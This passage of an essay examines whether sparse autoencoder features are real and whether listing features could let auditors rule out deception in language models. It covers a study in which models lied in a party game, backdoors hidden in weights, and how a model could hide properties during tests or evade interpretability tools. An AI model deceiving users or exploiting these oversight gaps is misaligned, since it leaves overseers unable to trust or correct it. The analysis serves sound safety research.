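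Even the number of features can depend on the geometry that a method assumes. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) distinguishes two ways for a dictionary to capture a curved structure. It can contain directions whose combinations cover the space around the curve, or points along the curve that act as landmarks. For example, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. This circle could be described with a few directions, with seven landmarks, or as a single feature. All three descriptions are compatible with the circle's existence, so the disagreement is about whether there is only one correct way to divide it into features.

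Smaller design choices affect how latents relate to each other. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, trained four families of SAE on a layer of Pythia 160M and varied the encoder. For latents i and j with directions dᵢ and dⱼ and values zᵢ and zⱼ, they measured

Iᵢⱼ = (dᵢ·dⱼ) × average of zᵢzⱼ

Interference between two latents is large when they point in similar directions and are often strongly active together. In the most constrained version of the autoencoder, the encoder and decoder had to use the same directions, with a fixed length and no added constants. Latents that were often active together then became nearly perpendicular, but they could keep similar directions when the encoder had more freedom. A researcher who infers from two latents' similar directions that the model treats their concepts as related may therefore be seeing an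 effect of the encoder. Costa and Tolooshams do not say which arrangement matches the model's own concepts.

### Tests of individual latents

A clear label can make a latent look like something the model has learned. To check this, Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models and on copies with random weights (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025, revised January 2026). A language model described each sampled latent, then used the description to judge whether highlighted words in new texts activated the latent.

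In many settings the descriptions scored about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. The scores fell to near chance only in a control where every occurrence of a word got a new random vector. Heap and colleagues suggest that text is already sparse, since most words are rare, and that a random network may largely preserve this structure. However, latents in later layers were less tied to single words in the trained models, while they remained simple word detectors in the random networks. The scores also separated trained from random networks better in the smallest models.

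The random networks' activations carry information about which word they are processing, so a realist might say that these networks really do represent words. But the networks have not learned to use that information. High label scores are therefore poor evidence for the causal role thesis, and they don't show that training produced the feature. Heap and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely compare their results with those from random networks.

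Another problem is that a researcher who searches thousands of latents will find some that correlate with almost any label by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addresses this with knockoffs, a statistical method that creates a decoy for each latent. The decoys imitate the correlations among the real latents but carry no extra information about the label. Enkhbayar trained a classifier on both and computed, for each latent j,

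Wⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|

where βⱼ and β̃ⱼ are the weights the classifier gives to the latent and its decoy. A latent passes if W is above a threshold, chosen so that on average no more than 10% of those that pass are false discoveries.

Enkhbayar applied this method to the 512 most active latents in an SAE for Pythia 70M, using film reviews labelled positive or negative, and 129 passed. Enkhbayar describes the other 75% as noise or spurious correlations, which goes too far, because a latent for actors' names could be real but unrelated to whether a review is positive. The guarantee also assumes that the latents' values follow a bell curve, although most SAE latents are zero on most inputs. The method doesn't intervene on the model, so it tests a latent's relevance to a task and not its causal role, and a latent for the word "terrible" in a random network would probably pass too.

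Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, did intervene, mostly in a small artificial model that represented 22 known features in eight dimensions. In a well-trained SAE, every feature had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. But for two features, the matching latent was never active when the feature was present. The model had represented some pairs of features as opposite directions on the same line, and the SAE had only one latent for each of these lines. Because ReLU discards negative values, the latent responded to only one feature in the pair. The matching score ignored the sign, so it counted the latent as a match for both. Steering opposite to the latent's direction could still produce the feature it failed to detect.

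The abstract says that up to 77% of recovered features are causally inert in a deliberately degraded SAE, but most of the matches behind that figure were below the 0.90 threshold. When Bal repeated the experiment, 3 of 18 recovered features were inert in the degraded SAE and 2 of 22 in the good one. In GPT-2, 1 of 7 was inert. These samples are small, but they show why a matching direction isn't enough to establish that a latent detects a feature.

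### What realists can say in reply

Realists can point to the latents that do recur. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each latent was to have a similar counterpart in an independently trained SAE. The stable latents carried most of the information needed to rebuild activations and preserve the model's predictions. Unstable latents had little effect individually, and most responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text. If we weight latents by their effect, SAEs with different seeds may agree much more than a figure like 42% suggests.

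Gerasimov and colleagues also found structure behind the unstable latents. In their artificial data, SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the same low-dimensional spaces but divided them into different latents. If a feature occupies a plane, for example, one SAE may describe it with one pair of directions and another SAE with a different pair. A realist can say that the plane is the feature, just as one can say that a network stores a location without claiming that it uses latitude and longitude. The realist can then still hold that the feature exists, and possibly that the plane is unique, but not that the directions within it are.

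A latent that recurs across seeds is unlikely to be an accident of one training run, but it could still result from the biases of the training objective, which all the SAEs share. In the coloured-shapes example, every SAE with nine latents might find the same nine combinations, even though we built the activations from six directions. Absorption also recurs across SAEs.

Realists can also compare SAEs to early telescopes, which gave different pictures of the same Saturn. Several of the experiments support this comparison. Chanin and colleagues, Hindupur and colleagues, and Bal all put known structure into artificial data and found that SAEs missed or misdescribed it. But we know the right answer in those cases only because the researchers chose it. A realist who blames bad measurement for SAEs' failures on a language model also has to be more cautious about their successes there. Those successes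 need support from other methods, as in the experiment on "short", where a probe and an ablation agreed about information that the expected latent had missed.

Better objectives might also bring the methods into agreement. Costa and Tolooshams point to mathematical results showing that dictionary learning can recover a true dictionary, typically when features are sparse and independent and their directions don't overlap too much. Chanin and colleagues' first artificial dataset met these conditions, and their SAE recovered its features perfectly. Features that form a hierarchy are not independent, and neither are features that exclude each other, such as colours. Researchers have developed new objectives for such cases, including the one used in Matryoshka SAEs, which is meant to reduce absorption.

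We could try to repair the coloured-shapes example by adding a cost μ for every latent in the dictionary. The totals are then

six latents: 2λ + 6μ

nine latents: 1.41λ + 9μ

The six-latent dictionary scores better if μ is more than about 0.2λ, but the researcher chooses μ. She could base that choice on a test of which dictionary reconstructs combinations missing from the training data, which would be a better reason than preferring six latents.

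The best evidence for uniqueness would be SAEs with different designs, each tuned on tests like this, learning the same features. Current results are mostly discouraging. Longer training increases the overlap between seeds, as a realist would hope, but Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlap less, which counts against the strong feature hypothesis.

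## Listing every feature as a route to safety

If larger and better dictionaries converged on a single list of features, auditors could check every item on it. Elhage, Hume and colleagues suggested this in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), before SAEs came into wide use. They wanted a way to be confident that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate people. They thought that listing all of its features would help, because it would give auditors a "universal quantifier over the fundamental units of neural network computation". In logic, a universal quantifier means "for every".

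Olah, a co-author of that paper, explained in *Interpretability Dreams* why those words matter. Machine learning usually measures average performance over a distribution of inputs, but "a model will never lie" is a claim about the worst case, including inputs unlike any in the tests. Auditors can't check every input. Even the small language model decomposed in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) takes up to 512 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,277, which allows more than 10²⁴⁰⁰ different inputs. A list of features might have millions of entries, but a computer could work through it. Olah hoped that a complete list would capture all of a model's behaviour "in some sense", though he called the idea vague.

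Superposition is the main obstacle both works discuss. If every feature had its own neuron, a list of the neurons would be a list of the features. When directions overlap, removing one changes the readings for others, so researchers can't find one, remove it and look for the next. Elhage and colleagues considered training models without superposition, recovering the directions after training (as SAEs try to do), and combining the two.

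They also said that "there is no deceptive behaviour feature" isn't quite the claim they wanted. A model that understands fraud, spy novels or poker has to represent deception. They proposed a subtler claim, which we can write as

for every feature f: if f represents deceptive behaviour, then f plays no part in circuits X, Y and Z

where X might be the circuit that determines what the model tells users about its own work. The full argument for safety then needs five premises:

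1. The model has a determinate set of features.
2. Some method can find all of them.
3. Auditors can tell when the method has done so.
4. Auditors can judge whether each feature is safe in the role it plays.
5. Any harmful behaviour must pass through a feature that they would judge unsafe.

If all five are true and every feature passes, the model has no harmful behaviour. Elhage and colleagues made a weaker claim, that listing every feature is a significant step towards showing that certain circuits don't exist.

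### Whether the list has to be unique

Instrumentalists deny that there is a determinate set of features, and so do realists who accept existence but reject uniqueness. To see how much this damages the argument, we can go back to the model of coloured shapes and add a neuron that triggers something harmful:

n = ReLU(c_blue·x + s_square·x − 1.5)

The neuron's value is 0.5 for a blue square and 0 for every other input. An auditor with the nine-latent dictionary tests the latents one at a time, finds that the blue-square latent activates the neuron, and fails the model. An auditor with the six-latent dictionary also tests latents one at a time but passes the model, because neither "blue" nor "square" activates the neuron on its own. She would find the problem if she also tested pairs of latents.

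The argument needs a unique list of features only if the safety claim is about the features on it. If the claim is about what the model does, any complete list is enough, as long as auditors work out what its features do together. An instrumentalist can therefore repair this premise, though the check takes longer. The other four premises are problems for realists too.

### Reconstruction error and the unexplained remainder

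No current method finds everything. The usual measure of what an SAE misses is the fraction of variance unexplained:

FVU = average of ‖x − x̂‖² / average of ‖x − x̄‖²

Here x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction, and x̄ is the average activation. An SAE that reconstructs every activation perfectly scores 0, and one that always outputs the average scores 1.

Published scores can make a dictionary look almost complete when it isn't. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trace this to a few extremely large values in the activations of many language models. These values put most of the variance along a single direction, which SAEs reconstruct almost perfectly. If that direction has a share w of the variance, then

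FVU outside that direction ≈ FVU / (1 − w)

In GPT-2, the dominant direction accounts for about 97% of the total variance, and the SAE leaves only 0.4% of the total unexplained. But it leaves about 13% (0.4% / 0.03) of the variance outside that direction unexplained. For Qwen-2.5-7B, an SAE that explains 99.96% of the total variance leaves 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Across the models Delisle and Tan tested, this share ranges from 12% to 33%. Their dictionaries were small, with four latents per activation dimension, so larger ones would probably do better.

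Variance may not be what matters for safety, so researchers also run the model on the SAE's reconstruction and measure how much worse it predicts text. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* reports SAEs for Gemma 2 2B that recover between 98% and 99.7% of the loss, but they used roughly 1,000 to 2,000 active latents per token, which is hardly sparse. The scale is also generous, because 0% usually means the model's performance with the activation deleted, which is terrible. A harsher scale uses the share of its training that the original model had needed to reach the same performance. Bushnaq and colleagues recount that an SAE with 16 million latents on one layer of GPT-4 scored 10% on this scale.

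A realist might expect bigger dictionaries to find the features that are still missing. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that bigger dictionaries may capture only part of what current ones miss. They fitted the best linear map from a model's activations to the SAE's errors, and called the part of the error that this map couldn't predict "nonlinear". They found that in middle layers of two Gemma 2 models, the nonlinear error stayed about the same as dictionaries grew by orders of magnitude at fixed sparsity, and they guess that this would continue at larger sizes. SAEs trained on the nonlinear error did worse and had less interpretable latents than SAEs trained on the linear part.

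Some of this remainder may be too dense for any sparse method. Suppose part of an activation is spread evenly over k perpendicular directions, and a dictionary of those directions can use only K of them at a time. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) proves that the expected share it captures is at most of the order of K log k / k. Ignoring constant factors, this bound is about 13% for K = 64 and k = 4,000.

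Engels and colleagues found that the nonlinear error worsens the model's predictions in proportion to its size, so the model seems to use at least some of what the SAE leaves out. This is evidence against a realist who replies that the remainder is noise and therefore not a feature. An instrumentalist would treat the remainder as a limit on how far to trust the dictionary's predictions, and neither can say that the auditors have checked everything.

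SAEs on more layers will not fix this on their own. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, up to 27 billion parameters, but each SAE can still miss part of what its layer represents.

### Knowing when the list is complete

Even a tiny reconstruction error would not show that a list of features is complete. Suppose a feature is present on one token in a million and, when present, contributes as much as the average variance of an activation. Leaving it out of the dictionary raises the fraction of variance unexplained by about 0.000001. Elhage and colleagues expected language models to have many features this rare. Models have information about people with only modest public profiles, including several of the paper's authors, who presumably come up less than once in a million tokens.

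Zero error isn't enough either, because a dictionary without a size limit can memorise its data. Give every activation in the data its own latent, with a direction of length 1 that points exactly along it. One active latent then rebuilds each activation perfectly. This is also the cheapest possible solution under the L1 penalty. If x is a sum of directions dⱼ of length 1, with values fⱼ that are never negative, then

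‖x‖ = ‖f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …‖ ≤ f₁ + f₂ + …

The penalty for an exact reconstruction therefore can't be lower than λ‖x‖, and the memorised dictionary reaches that minimum for every activation. Training would favour this dictionary if the SAE's encoder could pick out each point, though the encoder may be too simple to do so. The dictionary would contain no information about the model beyond the data used to build it.

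Bushnaq and colleagues make a similar argument about weights. They imagine someone inventing a separate set of weights for each text in the training data, chosen to give the original model's output on that text. Together, these sets would reproduce the model's behaviour on the training data, but someone could make them without looking inside the model.

Auditors can catch pure memorisation by testing the dictionary on new data, but a dictionary that passes may still lack features that neither the old nor the new data activated. A realist believes there is a right answer about which features are missing, but has no complete list to check the dictionary against.

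### Harmless features and harmful behaviour

Once the safety claim is about circuits, auditors need to know how features affect each other as well as which ones exist. A list of 10,000 features has about 50 million pairs, and a pair may interact differently on different inputs.

Researchers can trace these effects with a transcoder, which is like an SAE but learns to predict a layer's output from its input. It replaces the MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. The technical paper *Gemma Scope 2* explains that the connections between two transcoders' latents become simple and linear if researchers freeze the attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens. This makes circuits easier to study but leaves out why the model moved that information. An auditor may most need to understand why if a model lies only when an earlier sentence suggests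 that nobody will check.

Harmless features can also combine to cause harm. A model may have features for the style of an IT department, for urgency and for password resets, and need all of them to write honest emails. Together they can also produce a phishing email. Auditors could check combinations, but there are about 167 billion ways to choose three features from 10,000.

A realist might answer that the model must at some point represent the email as phishing, and that this representation will appear as a feature of its own. This may often be true, but a model can also write the email one word at a time without representing that it is phishing, just as AlphaZero can choose a move without storing the reason anywhere. A complete list of features could therefore fail to show that the model is writing a phishing email, even if every feature on the list is real.

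A list of features in the activations also leaves out some of the model's computation. Activations are the results of computations that the weights and nonlinear functions perform. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that methods based on activations use simpler functions of a different form to imitate a layer, which makes it hard to predict how the real layer will behave on unfamiliar data. An SAE also learns only from activations that its training texts produce. If a backdoor needs a password that doesn't appear in those texts, the weights contain the backdoor, but the SAE's training data may not include any activation that reveals it.

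### Coverage of behaviour in place of completeness

An instrumentalist can give up on completeness and claim something that auditors are able to test. The claim adapts the earlier condition for adequacy, which compared a model's behaviour M with the behaviour F that a set of features predicts. For inputs x and interventions i drawn from a stated distribution D, the auditors claim that

distance(F(x, i), M(x, i)) ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − δ

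Auditors of a customer-service model might report that, on conversations like last year's, the dictionary predicts the chance that the model will offer a refund to within 2 percentage points in 99.9% of cases, including when they ablate any one latent. They can check this claim on a fresh sample.

*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) uses a measure of this kind. It puts the SAE's reconstruction in place of the real activation and defines the gap

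ε_loss = average over D of |loss of the model − loss with the SAE|

Because of the absolute value, texts where the SAE improves the predictions can't cancel out texts where it worsens them. But the measure covers only prediction loss, and auditors would want to measure the behaviour they are worried about.

The input distribution matters as much as the size of the reconstruction error. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) used a small model trained on simple children's stories and found that inputs unlike the training data often had larger reconstruction errors and needed more latents. This suggests that a sudden rise in error could warn auditors that a deployed model has left the range they tested. But the error doesn't always rise on unfamiliar inputs, so a low error doesn't prove that an input is familiar.

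A coverage claim also omits the words "for every", so it allows exceptions. A model that tells one dangerous lie in 100,000 conversations could satisfy the customer-service claim even if the dictionary predicts none of the lies. This is a loss, because auditors wanted a complete list in order to cover the worst case. A realist with an incomplete list can't cover it either, but auditors who make a coverage claim at least state how much they left out.

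### Compact proofs

Another approach is to prove how well a model performs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 very small transformers, each with one layer and no MLP, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The models attend much more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. On average, they are right 99.92% of the time.

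The simplest way to prove this is to run each model on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) inputs. This gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations, and the number of inputs grows exponentially with sequence length. Gross and colleagues used their understanding of the models to find shorter proofs. They showed that a model must answer a sequence correctly if it answers correctly on certain simpler sequences with at most three different numbers. Checking only those simpler sequences takes about 2²⁵ operations, some 4 million times fewer, and proves an accuracy of at least 95%.

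Even shorter proofs rely on more of the explanation, such as the claim that attention depends almost entirely on the size of a number. They take about 2²¹ operations, but the best of them proves an accuracy of only about 70%, and some variants prove almost nothing.

The proofs stay valid even if the explanation behind them is wrong, because Gross and colleagues assume that whatever the explanation leaves out will do as much damage as possible. A bad explanation therefore makes the guarantee weaker. They also found that, for proofs of similar length, the guarantee was tighter for models that fitted the explanation more closely. Realists and instrumentalists can both use this test, since it is based on what auditors can prove with an explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends it for any explanation of a model's mechanisms, and cites later uses of it by Wu and colleagues and by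 Jaburi and colleagues.

The same worst-case reasoning makes the method hard to scale. When Gross and colleagues simplified three matrices separately, the combined error was small in practice, but the worst case they had to allow for was orders of magnitude larger, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why small errors fail to build up across layers. A large language model has many more layers across which errors can build up.

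A proof also needs an exact definition of success. "Outputs the largest number" is easy to define, and the method works for any other property that someone can specify formally. Olah thought it very unclear how to formally specify "deliberate" deception. Like a coverage claim, the proof concerns average performance over a distribution, so a 95% guarantee doesn't identify which 5% of inputs might fail.

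### Parameter decomposition

Parameter decomposition looks for mechanisms in a model's weights. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) gives the reasoning behind it: if training writes mechanisms into the weights, researchers should look for them there. The method of Bushnaq and colleagues splits each weight matrix W into a sum of simple parts:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part measures how far the incoming activation points along v and writes a proportional amount along u. Training is designed to minimize the number of parts the model needs on each input. The parts it doesn't need should be removable, wholly or partly, in any combination, including combinations that an adversarial search picks to do the most damage.

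This last condition is meant to exclude memorisation. If every text had its own separate set of weights, switching on the sets for two texts together would usually spoil the output for both. The condition also covers parts that cancel each other out. If two parts push the output in opposite directions, removing both may change nothing, but removing only one will change the output, so the method has to count both as necessary.

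Earlier versions of parameter decomposition worked mainly on toy models. Bushnaq and colleagues applied their version to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They found about 10,000 parts in use, with an average of 205 that mattered at each token. When they kept only the parts that mattered, the model performed as well as the original had after 8% to 12% of its training compute. When they partly removed the others at random instead, it performed as well as the original had after 27%.

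The method did worse in adversarial tests. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the change in the model's output by KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predictions are identical. After 20 steps of adversarial search the divergence was 0.83, and after 320 steps it was 40. So removing certain combinations of parts that the method marks as unnecessary can change the output drastically.

They don't think a good decomposition has to survive every such attack. They suggest asking which removals researchers would realistically want to make, which is an instrumentalist's standard. But they also say that parts with all the desired properties would be strong candidates for the model's true mechanisms, if one accepts that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

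One attraction for an auditor is that the parts and a leftover term add up exactly to the matrices that the method decomposes. A backdoor in those matrices must be somewhere in the sum, even if no text has ever triggered it. An auditor might still miss it, because the method might leave it in the leftover term or spread it over parts that seem to do nothing. Bushnaq and colleagues also have not yet explained how the parts interact through the network's nonlinear functions.

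Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, find only the parts of a model that process a chosen set of inputs and let one large catch-all component handle the rest. From a four-layer model they extracted a smaller one that handles only CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages, using about 7% of the computation that the full decomposition had taken. In a 12-layer model they deleted and rewired memorised sequences with negligible effects on other inputs. Auditors could use this method to examine a behaviour they already suspect, but they have to supply the inputs that bring it out. Elhage and colleagues wanted a complete list partly to catch problems that nobody had thought to look for.

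## What a failed search for a deception feature shows

A complete list of features would settle whether a model has one for deception. Auditors don't have such a list, but they can still search for deception in particular and report that they found nothing. The sentence "we found no deception feature" could then mean any of four things:

1. No latent in this dictionary has a label that mentions deception.
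2. No method the auditors tried isolates a representation of deception.
3. The model has no representation of deception.
4. The model will not deceive its users.

Anyone can check the claim about labels by reading them. But labels can mislead, and a latent that tracks deception might be labeled as being about politics or formal letters. Before auditors can say that no method isolates deception, they have to look past the labels, for example by training probes and testing many latents on cases where they know the model is lying.

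To conclude from a failed search that a model has no representation of deception, auditors also need an argument that their methods would have found one. Taken literally, this conclusion is almost certainly false for any capable language model, because a model has to represent deception to understand a spy novel. But auditors are looking for a representation that is active when the model itself deceives someone.

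Even if the model had no representation of deception, it might still deceive its users, just as it might write a phishing email one word at a time without representing it as phishing. Nor would finding such a representation show that the model deceives users, because a model could represent its own lies very clearly and never lie outside fiction.

### Whether the claim has a truth value

Suppose someone asks whether the model of coloured shapes has a feature for blue squares. The nine-latent dictionary has a latent for them, but the equally accurate six-latent dictionary doesn't. For a strict instrumentalist, the question has no true answer until someone names a dictionary, just as a village belongs to no electoral district until someone draws the districts.

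For this instrumentalist, "the model has no representation of deception" has the same defect. The claim about labels doesn't, because it is about a named dictionary. The claim about methods reports experiments, and it is definite once the auditors say what counts as isolating a representation. "The model will not deceive its users" is about what the model will write, so it is true or false on either view, although people may disagree about what counts as deception.

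Some instrumentalists are less strict. Van Fraassen took scientific theories literally, so a follower of his can say that the model either has the representation or lacks it, but that auditors needn't believe either claim. An instrumentalist could also substitute a definite claim that auditors can test, such as "no linear probe trained on these 2,000 statements does better than chance", but this is only a more precise report about one method.

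A realist thinks the model either has a deception feature or doesn't, but has no special way to find out which. The model may have one that every method missed. So realists and instrumentalists both have to ask how good the search was.

### The search as a test

Suppose auditors think there is a 5% chance that a model would deceive its users. Their search raises a false alarm for 1% of honest models and catches a fraction d of deceptive ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model is deceptive after the search finds nothing is

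0.05 × (1 − d) / [0.05 × (1 − d) + 0.95 × 0.99]

Suppose there are 10,000 such models, of which 500 are deceptive. The search finds nothing in 9,405 of the 9,500 honest models. If it catches 90% of the deceptive ones, it misses the other 50, so 50 of the 9,455 models that pass are deceptive, or about 0.5%. If it catches only 30%, then 350 of the 9,755 that pass are deceptive, or about 3.6%. The auditors' initial estimate was 5%, so passing the weaker search changes it very little.

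The false-alarm rate hardly affects these figures, which would be about 0.7% and 4.4% even if it were 20%. It matters much more when the search finds something. With a 1% false-alarm rate, the weaker search flags 150 deceptive models and 95 honest ones, so a flagged model has a 61% chance of being deceptive, up from 5% before the search. A search can therefore provide good evidence of deception if it finds something, even if finding nothing would be almost no evidence of honesty.

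Auditors can measure the detection rate only on models they already know to be deceptive, such as model organisms. Suppose they want a clean result to reduce the chance of deception from 5% to 0.1%. The search would have to catch about 98% of deceptive models. If it catches all n known cases, auditors can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below roughly 3/n. To show that the search is good enough, they would therefore need to test it on about 160 deceptive models with no misses.

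The search's detection rate applies to deceptive models that nobody has identified only if they resemble the models used to measure it. The rate may not carry over to a model that deceives in a different way, whether auditors appeal to a shared mechanism, as a realist might, or to the search's track record.

Behavioural tests have a worse problem, because a model that hides a property during testing leaves the same record as one that never had it (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026, *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*). A clean record is equally likely from either model, so it leaves the chance of deception at 5%. Seth and Sankarapu don't think interpretability is mature enough to compensate for this on its own.

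### Latents labelled "deception"

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested whether latents with deception labels are active when a model lies. They wrote a transcript of a party game in which the model secretly leads one of two factions. After five rounds of invented play, the other players demand to know which side it is on. The rules forbid lying, but nobody enforces them, and the researchers prompted the model to play ruthlessly to win. All 38 models lied at least once, although some had as few as two trials.

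They then examined latents from Gemma Scope, a published set of SAEs for Gemma 2. Latents labelled "deception and betrayal", "falsehoods in political speech", "deception and manipulation" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive in most examples of lying from the game. Only a latent for secrecy was reliably active. An auditor who searched the labels for deception and monitored the latents she found would have missed most of the lies. DeLeeuw and colleagues don't give a detection rate that we could put into the formula.

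The four latents were also inactive on selected reports in which GPT-4, playing a stock trader, concealed insider trading. This tested only whether Gemma's latents activate on lies that another model wrote.

To test for causal effects, DeLeeuw and colleagues steered Llama 3.3 70B with more than 100 hand-picked latents. Suppressing individual latents with deception labels did not stop the model from lying. The same tool could stop the model from mentioning bananas, so steering worked for at least one simple topic.

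There were three exceptions. Suppressing three latents at once occasionally prevented the lie, but made the text much less coherent. Turning up a latent labelled "People falling for deception or trickery" could make the model lie when it otherwise wouldn't. Turning up "Articles and linking words in formal declarations", which few auditors would think to check in a search for deception, produced guilty confessions.

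These results are preliminary. DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest that the latents for lying may be so closely tied to playing the game that suppressing them ruins the model's play. If so, steering could have reached the mechanism behind the lie in some of the runs that produced garbled output. Bluffing in a game may also differ from deceiving a user, in which case a latent for deceiving users could correctly stay inactive during a bluff.

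DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success when they ignored the labels. They gave a Llama model 149 prompts about insider trading and compared SAE activations for prompts where it made the trade with those where it refused. The two groups looked clearly different in their plots. But the latents that differed most in one of the two SAEs had labels such as "Quantity fields in structured data" and "Financial trading transactions", so these latents may have tracked the contents of a trade order. Making an illegal trade is also not the same as lying about it. And with 65,000 latents and only 149 prompts, some latents would differ by chance.

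*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compares probes trained on the activations of Gemma 2 27B with probes trained on its SAE latents. At the one layer tested, the latent probes generally did about as well as the activation probes or slightly worse, except on some tests that put the model under pressure to cause harm. The SAE therefore seems to keep much of the information about lying, even if no single latent with a suitable label does. This is why a search through labels can fail when another method would succeed.

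### Latents that miss their own concept

A latent can also have an accurate label and still be inactive on many of the texts the label describes. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) defines a latent's sensitivity as the probability that it is active on texts similar to those known to activate it. Researchers can easily miss low sensitivity when they check labels in the usual way, because they start from texts where the latent is active.

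To measure sensitivity, Tian and colleagues collected 15 short texts that activated a latent and asked a language model to write ten more like them. The latent's score is the fraction of the new texts that activated it. They didn't give the language model a description of the latent, because an overly broad one would have produced texts that shouldn't be expected to activate it.

They applied this to an SAE with about a million latents on a layer of Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. To check that the new texts were fair tests, people compared them with the originals without knowing which were which. They judged 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its usual examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it.

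Most latents scored well, but the average score fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 for those with a million. A larger dictionary may be more likely to contain a latent for some specific kind of deception, but its latents are on average less reliable.

The averages could be too optimistic for deception. Tian and colleagues excluded latents that activated fewer than 15 times in 2 million tokens, and those that often stopped activating when the text was cut to about 20 tokens. In the largest SAEs, these rules excluded 79% of the latents. A latent for the model's own lies might well be rare and would probably need a long context, since whether a sentence is a lie depends on what the model knows.

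Sensitivity is also only one part of the detection rate. Suppose the dictionary has a 70% chance of containing a suitable latent, the auditors have an 80% chance of recognising it, and the latent has an 86% chance of being active when the model deceives. The search would then catch only about 48% of deceptive models (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.86). Auditors can improve on this by testing several conversations, but not if the latent is inactive on a whole category of lies, just as the "starts with S" latent was inactive on "short".

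### Nanda's case against relying on interpretability

A deceptive model can produce whatever answers its testers want, but faking its internal computation seems much harder. This makes interpretability attractive as a safeguard. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggests that if developers could look inside models, they might be able to systematically block all jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). They now have to find each one by trial and error.

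Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to think interpretability was the only realistic way to get highly reliable safeguards against deceptive AI. He now thinks this argument holds behavioural tests to a stricter standard than interpretability. Researchers have no independent record of what a model computes, so they struggle to measure their progress. Models also seem to combine some clean structure with a long tail of messy rules and special cases. Nanda guesses deception would be in the clean part, but he isn't sure. A capable model might also learn to arrange its computation so that researchers can't interpret it with the available tools.

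Nanda's argument about proving a negative applies to a failed search. Auditors who understood 99% of a model would still have to rule out deception in the other 1%, and nobody knows what percentage would be enough. He is more hopeful that interpretability could show that a model is misaligned than that it could rule out deception, and the calculation above supports this difference.

By "highly reliable" Nanda means something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe, with a system far smarter than the people overseeing it. He doesn't expect behavioural methods to meet this standard either. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with him, says the most ambitious vision Nanda once had for interpretability is "probably dead". But Nanda still thinks the field is worth pursuing, and he told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes" as part of a portfolio of methods.

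Using several search methods helps most if they miss different deceptive models. Two searches that each catch 30% of deceptive models will together catch 51% if their misses are independent. A clean result from both lowers the estimated probability that a model is deceptive from 5% to about 2.6%. If both searches miss exactly the same models, the second adds nothing.

Some people who replied to Nanda try to avoid having to prove a negative. One suggests that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only the part they understood and discard the rest, including any deception hidden there. An instrumentalist could accept this as easily as a realist, because the claim is now about a new system that researchers built from their explanation. But others answer that existing explanations cover at most about half of even the small parts of models they describe. An SAE's reconstruction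 could also carry information that nobody has understood, encoded in the exact values of its latents.

Another reply is that auditors only need to know whether deception is high and rising from one generation of models to the next, or low and falling. The reasoning is that a capable, nearly aligned model will either pretend to be aligned or help its developers align its successor. Measuring a trend is easier than proving that there is no deception. However, a detector with a low detection rate could show a decline only because newer models deceive in ways it misses.

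A third reply is that simple questioning may reveal less about a commercial model's goals than it does in the experiments where it uncovers a model organism's hidden goals. Companies train their products much more heavily to sound friendly than researchers train model organisms. A commercial model's internals would then be more valuable as evidence. But if the two kinds of model differ this much, auditors also have less reason to expect a detection rate measured on model organisms to hold for commercial models.

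### Mechanisms nobody has thought of

In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford discusses a general problem with arguments of this kind. Konstantinou (2022), in *Kyle Stanford, "The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives"*, defines an eliminative inference as one that reaches a conclusion by ruling out all its competitors. A detective who clears every suspect but one has reason to accuse the last if the culprit was on her list. Stanford argues that scientists working on fundamental questions have repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives to their theories. He concludes that our best theories in those areas are probably false and that we should adopt a form of instrumentalism about them.

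Auditors make an eliminative inference when they conclude that a model is honest because they found neither a labelled latent nor a linear direction for deception. This inference may fail if deception takes a form they haven't considered. Researchers studying how neural networks do modular addition, for example, proposed two other explanations before they thought of the trigonometric integral.

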